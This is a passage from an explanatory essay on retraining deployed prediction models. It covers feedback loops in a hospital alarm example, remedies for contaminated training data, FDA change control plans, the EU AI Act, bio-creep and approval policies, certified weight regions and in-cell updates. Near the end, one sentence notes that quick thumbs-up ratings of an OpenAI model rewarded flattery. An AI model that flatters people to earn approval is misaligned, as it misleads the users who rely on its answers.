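Whether such a loop reaches a stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged, depends on a condition that Perdomo and colleagues worked out. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε (epsilon), measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If engineers move the model's parameters by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance. γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss, the penalty for errors, as the parameters change. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best setting, so a shift in the data moves that setting only a little. β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change. When β is large, a small shift in the data can move the parameters a long way. Each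 retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever the condition holds. In the online shop, γ and β were both 1 and ε was the strength of the loop.

Suppose that 40 in 100 hospital patients with certain signs die without extra care. The model displays their risk of death, and for each percentage point displayed, staff prevent half a death per 100 patients. Deaths per 100 are then 40 − 0.5 × the displayed risk. After each period, the hospital resets the displayed risk to the latest death rate. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are 1 and ε is 0.5, so the displayed risk settles.

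Now the hospital replaces the display with an alarm that sounds if the estimated risk is 25 per cent or more. When it sounds, 20 in 100 patients die, and when it doesn't, 40 in 100 die.

| Period | Display: estimated risk | Display: deaths per 100 | Alarm: estimated risk | Alarm: deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20 | 40% | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | 30 | 20% | 40 |
| 3 | 30% | 25 | 40% | 20 |
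| 4 | 25% | 27.5 | 20% | 40 |
| Long run | 26.7% | 26.7 | 40% and 20% in turn | 20 and 40 in turn |

The two designs give identical results in the first period, so a test at that stage would find no direct effect. But the system with the alarm never settles. Raising the estimate from 24.9 to 25 per cent halves the number of deaths, so no finite ε describes the response. The system therefore no longer meets the condition, even though the redesign didn't change the model or its training. Other structural changes could have the same result. Paging a doctor instead of displaying a number might raise ε, and weakening a penalty on large weights lowers γ.

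A stable point is not necessarily a good one. In the long run, 26.7 patients in 100 die, even though the displayed estimate is exactly right. If the hospital had never retrained the model, it would have kept displaying 40 per cent, and only 20 in 100 would have died, although the estimate would have been twice the actual death rate. (The example ignores the possibility that the extra care might have been taken from other patients.) *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* also finds that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients, and that a model getting worse at telling patients apart may be a sign that its use is helping them. The retrained models in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues also roughly settled, but at lower performance.

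The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining can diverge but doesn't have to. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that suitably regularised retraining can converge however strong the model's influence is, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In a hospital, that part might come from the illness itself. But the proof concerns only the direction of this signal, not its size, so a model might rank patients correctly and still misstate their risk. An alarm with a fixed threshold would then sound for too many or too few patients.

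### Recording whether staff acted

If hospitals recorded which patients' care a prediction had changed, engineers could treat those records differently in retraining. Vaid calls for such tracking in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*. Tracking is the least intrusive remedy for patients, but Vaid and colleagues say hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had built a tracking system. Stopping a model that is saving lives would also be ethically problematic.

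A record of treatment doesn't show that the alert prompted it. In the Toronto study, staff had already expected the deterioration in 36 of the 100 cases and might have acted without the alert.

It is also unclear what to do with the marked records. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, a model told which patients had received an intervention relied too heavily on that fact. Removing those patients leaves fewer examples of serious illness. Neither method fully restored the model's performance.

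Colacci and colleagues removed only patients who had an alert and no bad outcome, and found that this might help. But suppose 100 patients with the same signs all trigger alerts and 30 die. Removing the 70 survivors leaves 30 patients who all died, so the model would learn that the signs are always fatal. The AUC might not reveal this error, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

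### Withholding predictions at random

Engineers could instead withhold predictions for a random group of patients, whose outcomes would show what happens without the model. Bing randomised its advertising system for a similar reason. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, accept that withholding predictions gives accurate estimates but compare it to a randomised trial that never ends. Once staff rely on a model, its absence may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get. Adam and colleagues add that clinicians wouldn't trust a system that treated two similar patients differently by chance.

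The number of patients limits what the hospital can learn. Suppose it admits 5,000 patients a year and withholds predictions from 5 per cent of them, and that 10 per cent of patients die without alerts. Of these 250 patients, 25 would die. If the model normally catches 90 per cent of deaths, an estimate of that share from 25 deaths has a standard error of 6 percentage points. If alerts prevent a tenth of the deaths they predict, withholding them would cause about two extra deaths a year. Staff may also have learned from earlier alerts which signs to look for, so the hospital couldn't use this group to learn what would happen if the model had never existed.

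The ethical objection is much weaker before anyone knows whether a model helps. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two randomised trials of alerts for kidney injury. The alerts changed what doctors did but showed no benefit to patients in either trial. At non-teaching hospitals in one trial, 15.6 per cent of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without, so withholding the alerts there would have been safer.

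Other alerts may save many lives. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports preliminary results from a trial of an early warning system called CONCERN, which randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. Deaths fell by 35.6 per cent. If that result holds up, it would be hard to justify withholding the system's warnings for years to keep their effects out of the training data.

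### Modelling the intervention

Engineers can also try to calculate what would have happened without the intervention. The simplest way is to add treatment to the model's inputs, but doctors treat the sickest patients most, so a model may learn that treatment increases the risk of death. To prevent this, engineers would need data on everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

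Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the effect of treatment separately. It concerns the share of patients with an alert who would have died without the model:

corrected share = observed share + (deaths prevented by the model, per patient) / (share of patients with an alert).

Suppose the model raises the share of patients treated from 10 to 26 per cent, and treatment lowers the risk of death by 25 percentage points. The model then prevents 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 deaths per patient. If 20 per cent of patients have an alert and 30 per cent of those die, adding back the prevented deaths raises that 30 per cent to 0.30 + 0.04/0.20, or 50 per cent, so the uncorrected figure understates the alerts' accuracy.

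In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while the uncorrected ones were badly biased. But the method depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the treatment lowers the risk by only 15 points, the corrected share is 42 per cent. Estimating this effect from ordinary records requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, which no one can confirm from the records. An optimistic estimate of the treatment's effect makes the model look better and could keep a failing model in use, so the problem is ethical as well as statistical. The method corrects the monitoring figures but doesn't identify which survivors would have died without treatment, so it doesn't by itself supply clean data for retraining.

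A hospital could combine the last two remedies. It could withhold alerts at random for a few months after launch, while their benefit is still uncertain, to measure how many deaths the model prevents. It would have to measure again if the treatment or the staff's response to alerts changed, but by then doctors might be unwilling to work without the alerts.

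## Approving future changes in advance

When a hospital retrains a prediction model, somebody has to decide whether the new version can be used. Having a regulator review every version delays improvements, but without any review a faulty version may reach patients. One alternative is to decide in advance which changes a system may make. A regulator can approve a written plan for later updates, a statistical rule can determine which updates pass, or a mathematical certificate can limit how far the weights may move. Each method involves a forecast, because people approve the changes before seeing them.

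### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. For many years it approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and manufacturers had to apply again before making a significant change. A law passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

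FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- a description of the specific changes planned and the performance expected of the changed device;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with criteria that the change must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

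The current version is FDA's final guidance of August 2025, which keeps the same title and three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a covered update needs no new marketing application under this guidance, but some other modifications still do. The guidance is not legally binding, though the 2022 law is. FDA's parallel guidance for medical devices in general was still a draft in May 2026.

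A plan covers changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the manufacturer usually only needs to keep a record. ContaCT, for example, is a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that it caught 87 per cent of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89 per cent of the other scans (its specificity). A plan for a similar product might let the manufacturer retrain it on more scans every six months, as long as neither figure falls. The manufacturer would probably have to apply again if it later wanted the program to read patients' medical records as well and the plan didn't mention this.

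The manufacturer does the testing. FDA reviews the protocol in advance but does not approve each update made under it. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. A manufacturer that releases an update that failed the plan's criteria has departed from the plan. This generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction. The label should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance.

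The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, which FDA calls continuous learning, and updates that need a person's decision. So FDA could, in principle, authorise a device that updates itself without anyone releasing each version. It is unclear how many authorised devices have plans and whether any of them updates itself this way.

Manufacturers test each update on data gathered before anyone has used that update, so the tests measure only its direct effect. The protocol would also have to require monitoring after release, to measure the total effect, and specify what result would stop the updates.

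The 2022 law guards against one kind of slow decline. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a new device could qualify by matching one that had already become worse. A later version can be used for comparison once FDA has cleared it in a new application.

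### EU rules on learning after release

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and education. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

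Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider cannot list every future value of every weight, but it can describe the learning rule, the permitted data and the range within which performance should stay. The exemption's usefulness therefore depends on how well the provider can forecast that range.

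Article 15(4) of the Act also addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of these systems to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against such loops. This wording may be too narrow for the hospital models, because their correct warnings can also spoil the records used for retraining.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

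### Bio-creep and false approvals

Any plan of this kind needs a rule for comparing versions. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the plan accepts an update if it is at most one percentage point worse than the current version. The manufacturer might want such an update because it is cheaper to run. Ten updates that each follow the rule can then lower the accuracy to 80 per cent. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng and colleagues consider the risk greater for software, because a company can release a modification much faster than a new drug.

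Chance can also let bad updates through. Suppose a manufacturer proposes 20 useless changes and tests each at the 5 per cent level, so that each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

This can happen even if the manufacturer is honest, but the manufacturer may also have reasons to make changes that don't help patients. Feng and colleagues mention companies that modified products to extend patents or to make comparison harder for competitors.

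A stricter margin slows bio-creep but requires more data. Suppose two versions are equally accurate, but on 4 per cent of patients one is right and the other wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the new version is less than one percentage point worse, the manufacturer needs about 2,500 patients. With a margin of five points, it needs about 100. A manufacturer that updates every month may not have 2,500 new patients with known outcomes each time.

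Most medical tests have at least two measures of performance, which makes the creep harder to see. Feng and colleagues count an update as acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. With a margin of five points, an update could lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25. The next update could raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

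### Approval policies that limit the damage

Comparing every update with the first approved version prevents repeated small losses from adding up to a large fall below that version, but it doesn't protect later gains. Suppose again that the margin is one point. If the first version was 90 per cent accurate and the current one is 95 per cent accurate, an update that is 89 per cent accurate would pass. The fixed reference that the Oxford initiative and others recommend for language models has the same weakness.

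Feng and colleagues instead compare each proposal with every approved version, from oldest to newest, and reject it at the first failure. In the example, accuracy could fall below 94 per cent only if a bad version passed a test by chance. To limit such errors, they give the manufacturer an error budget. If 20 tests share a budget of 0.2 equally, each runs at the 1 per cent significance level, and the expected number of bad approvals among them is at most 0.2. Once a test is old enough, its share of the budget becomes available again.

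Another of their policies enlarges the budget whenever an update proves better than the best version confirmed so far. Approval alone is not enough, because a manufacturer could otherwise increase its budget by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

They tested the policies in simulations with a margin of five points, running each one 50 times. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing slightly worse models, as in the example with two measures. In another, proposals improved at first, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. In a third, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved models. Specificity behaved similarly in the first two simulations.

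| Policy | Declining proposals, at the end | Alternating proposals, at the end | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Useless model | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions, on a budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

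When proposals were declining, the policy that compared each one only with the latest version approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity. The policy that compared proposals only with the first version did badly when they alternated, because it allowed later updates to undo improvements. Comparing with all approved versions avoided both problems but delayed approvals. The effect of the delay shows in the last column, where nearly every proposal was an improvement and approving everything worked best. The frozen model looks especially poor in that column, but it had learned from only 20 patients, which regulators would probably not accept.

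The guarantee holds only if the patients and the data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions that kept changing which of two models was better. They arranged the proposals to look good at certain moments, although they were worse on average. The policy with a budget ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for never updating. The test was deliberately harsh, but a seasonal illness could cause a milder version of the same mistake.

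The policies also require the right answers, which may be unavailable if a device's results affect treatment, as in the hospital models. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their two policies with budgets cannot limit errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, while the policy handles the updates in between.

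### Approval when conditions shift

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), the approval policy itself learns from results. It has a safe option, which is to abstain and make no prediction for a patient. Abstaining has a fixed cost, δ, on the same scale as the loss from a wrong prediction. The policy then works as follows:

1. It starts with several approval strategies. One always abstains, one approves almost every update at once, and others test updates more or less strictly.
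2. It gives each strategy a weight and combines the models they approve, abstaining more often if the cautious strategies have more weight.
3. When the patients' outcomes arrive, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × its loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 in every period. If λ is 1.6, the average in Feng's simulations, the better strategy has 58 per cent of the weight after one period and 83 per cent after five.

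Feng proves that λ can be set so that the average loss never exceeds δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen beforehand. The proof allows the data to change in response to the model, so it covers some feedback loops. But it assumes a known limit on how much the expected loss of any model can rise from one period to the next. It also requires the true outcome for every patient in the monitoring data. In the simulations ε was 0.6 times δ, so the policy's average loss could in theory have been 60 per cent higher than if it had always abstained. Abstaining may also become more harmful as staff come to rely on the model.

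The simulations covered four patterns, two with shifting conditions and two with stable ones. The best simple strategy varied by pattern. In each pattern, a version of the learning policy that could choose among 12 strategies did at least as well as that pattern's best simple strategy.

Feng then used the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston. Every three months, a simulated manufacturer used the past two years of data to retrain a model that predicted deaths. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 between 2009 and 2019. Approving every retrained model gave an average loss of 0.075. The learning policy was more cautious and slightly less accurate, with an average loss of about 0.08, but it moved steadily towards approving everything, which was the right choice in this case.

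In a second test, models predicted the number of stars in Yelp reviews from their text. The average error of a model trained on reviews from January 2008 and then locked rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15. The learning policy did almost as well as the best simple strategy. Nobody acted on the predictions in either test, so they could not affect later data. The proof covers some feedback loops, but neither experiment tested how the policy handles a real one.

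### Certifying a region of weights

Statistical policies evaluate one proposed update at a time. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to look for a region of weights in which every setting meets a requirement. An engineer can then accept any update that stays in the region without testing it for that requirement, whatever data or training method produced it.

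For example, a model might have a single weight, w, and warn of illness when w times a blood measurement exceeds 10. Its weight is now 2, so it warns about measurements above 5. If it would be right for at least 90 per cent of the test patients with any cutoff from 4 to 6.25, the safe region is every w from 1.6 to 2.5. If retraining then produces a w of 2.8, the system uses projection, which replaces it with the nearest value in the region, 2.5.

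Real networks have too many weights to test every combination. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore consider regions with simple shapes, such as a box that gives each weight its own interval. They calculate limits on what the network could do anywhere in the box. If even the worst case within those limits meets the requirement, the whole box is safe. The limits are conservative, so the method may reject a safe region. To find a large box, the algorithm alternates between enlarging it and raising the penalty for breaking the requirement.

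A large safe region is useful because it leaves room to learn. A region containing only the present weights is perfectly safe but allows no learning. Even a large region may be wide only in directions that don't help with the next task, so the researchers either keep the weights that matter most for the old task nearly fixed or use a little data from the expected new task to choose which directions to widen. When a model has learned several tasks, an update must lie in the safe regions of all of them, so the room for learning can shrink with each task.

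The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate speech detection and adapting a model to several languages. They report that it matched or outperformed the usual techniques against forgetting, which offer no guarantee. The requirement in these tests was a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. The certificate is probabilistic because the researchers can check only a sample of the cases the requirement covers.

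A certificate covers only the written requirement. An average can hide serious failures, as with drift limits for language models, so engineers would need a separate requirement for patients with a rare disease.

The certificate also covers only a fixed population. In the equation from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, it limits the first term, the new model's error on data from the old one, but not the term in brackets, the difference the new model makes by changing the data. In principle, a small region could help limit that term too. If engineers knew how strongly the data respond to a change in the weights, they could calculate the largest shift any update in the region could cause. But they seldom know this, and the response may be abrupt where a small change in weights sets off an alarm.

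### Confining updates to the rounding gaps

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confines updates for a different purpose, to keep the released file of a language model recoverable. Companies often shrink a model by storing each weight as one of 16 codes, together with a scale shared by a group of weights. If the values that can be stored include 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 is stored as 0.3. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell and let each weight change only within its cell. A weight could move from 0.3 to 0.34, for instance, and rounding would still give its original code.

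Training cannot push a weight out of its cell, because the weight in use is

released value + M × tanh(learned number).

M is smaller than the distance to the edge of the cell, and tanh lies between −1 and 1. The update is a separate file, so an operator can subtract it and recover the released model exactly. This is useful when test reports, certificates and other software refer to that version.

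Liu and colleagues used the method on published models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families. The updated models could recall between 83 and 99 per cent of a set of real facts, which most of the models had been shown to lack before the update. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and all 24 billion constrained weights returned to their original codes. In a sequence of six updates to a smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell in each of two runs. A computer can easily detect such failures by comparing every code.

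The cells have limited capacity. In four sequences of updates to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimated the total capacity at roughly two to three and a half times what the first task used. An operator can make more room by rounding the updated weights and storing them as a new file, but this file is no longer linked to the certified version. Liu and colleagues treat it as a new major version that the operator must declare and measure.

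They tested the whole cycle on a model with 8 billion parameters. It learned six tasks, practised samples of the earlier ones and made a new file after every second task. In two runs, it kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But it lost plasticity, as its score on a task just after learning it fell over the sequence, from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run. Over the whole cycle it also lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, so the method did not prevent damage to abilities the model already had.

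An update can stay in the cells and still be unsafe. The researchers took an update whose training had gone wrong and moved every weight back into its cell. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with 11 to 29 for the released model. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that a released model's test results carry over to the updated one. Their guarantee covers the file, whereas the one from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues covers behaviour. Somebody could try to combine the two by certifying a smaller region inside the cells, but the failed update shows that the full cells are too large to certify.

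### Does freezing a model keep it safe?

All these methods treat the approved version as safe and its successors as the risk. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen system also becomes inadequate, because the world changes in four ways:

- The system changes it, as when recommendations alter what people like.
- Outside conditions change, through the seasons, worn equipment or new regulations.
- People change the goal, for instance by adding a safety rule.
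- Situations arise that the system never met in training, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible.

They argue that a system should keep learning if it is too limited to find a perfect policy but still receives a reward signal after release. A program that has solved checkers can't improve, so it can stay frozen. Their best example is Lyft's matching algorithm. Lyft's engineers admitted that an algorithm that updates itself is hard to trust, but the company credited it with shorter waits for riders and more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

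Feng's results support the claim that frozen models decline, but the speed varies widely. The intensive-care model became somewhat worse over ten years, while the frozen news model that Agarwal and colleagues tested had lost more than half its relative click rate by the third day. A yearly review might be enough for the intensive-care model but would come far too late for the news model.

Frozen models get worse over time, which is a reason to update them, but they don't have to learn continuously. The intensive-care model did well with an update every three months, and people could have tested each version before using it. New goals don't require continuous learning either, since people choose them and can retrain the model when they do. Rare disasters are a weak argument for continuous learning, because a system that learns from experience has to go through a disaster before it can learn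 from one.

The first of the four changes can even be a reason for caution, because a system that alters its own data may get worse by learning from them, as the simulated hospital models did. Behdin and colleagues require a reward signal, but that signal must also be accurate. Lyft can see within minutes whether a ride took place. A hospital sees only the outcome after treatment, and OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arrived quickly but rewarded flattery.

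How often to update therefore depends on both the rate of decline and the risk of each update. Suppose a frozen model loses 2 points of accuracy a year and an update restores them. Suppose also that each update has a 1 in 20 chance of introducing a fault that costs 10 points and lasts for a year before anyone finds it. The average loss with n updates a year is then

1/n + 0.5 × n.

The first term is the decline between updates, and the second is the expected loss from faults. One or two updates a year give an average loss of 1.5 points, and monthly updates give about 6. A model frozen for five years would end up 10 points worse. If conditions changed ten times as fast, the first term would be 10/n, and four or five updates a year would be best.

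Better tests reduce the second term and so justify more frequent updates. A regulator could also ask the manufacturer to measure the first term by regularly checking the approved version on recent cases. Approval of a frozen model would then include a date for the next check, just as a change control plan includes criteria for the next update.
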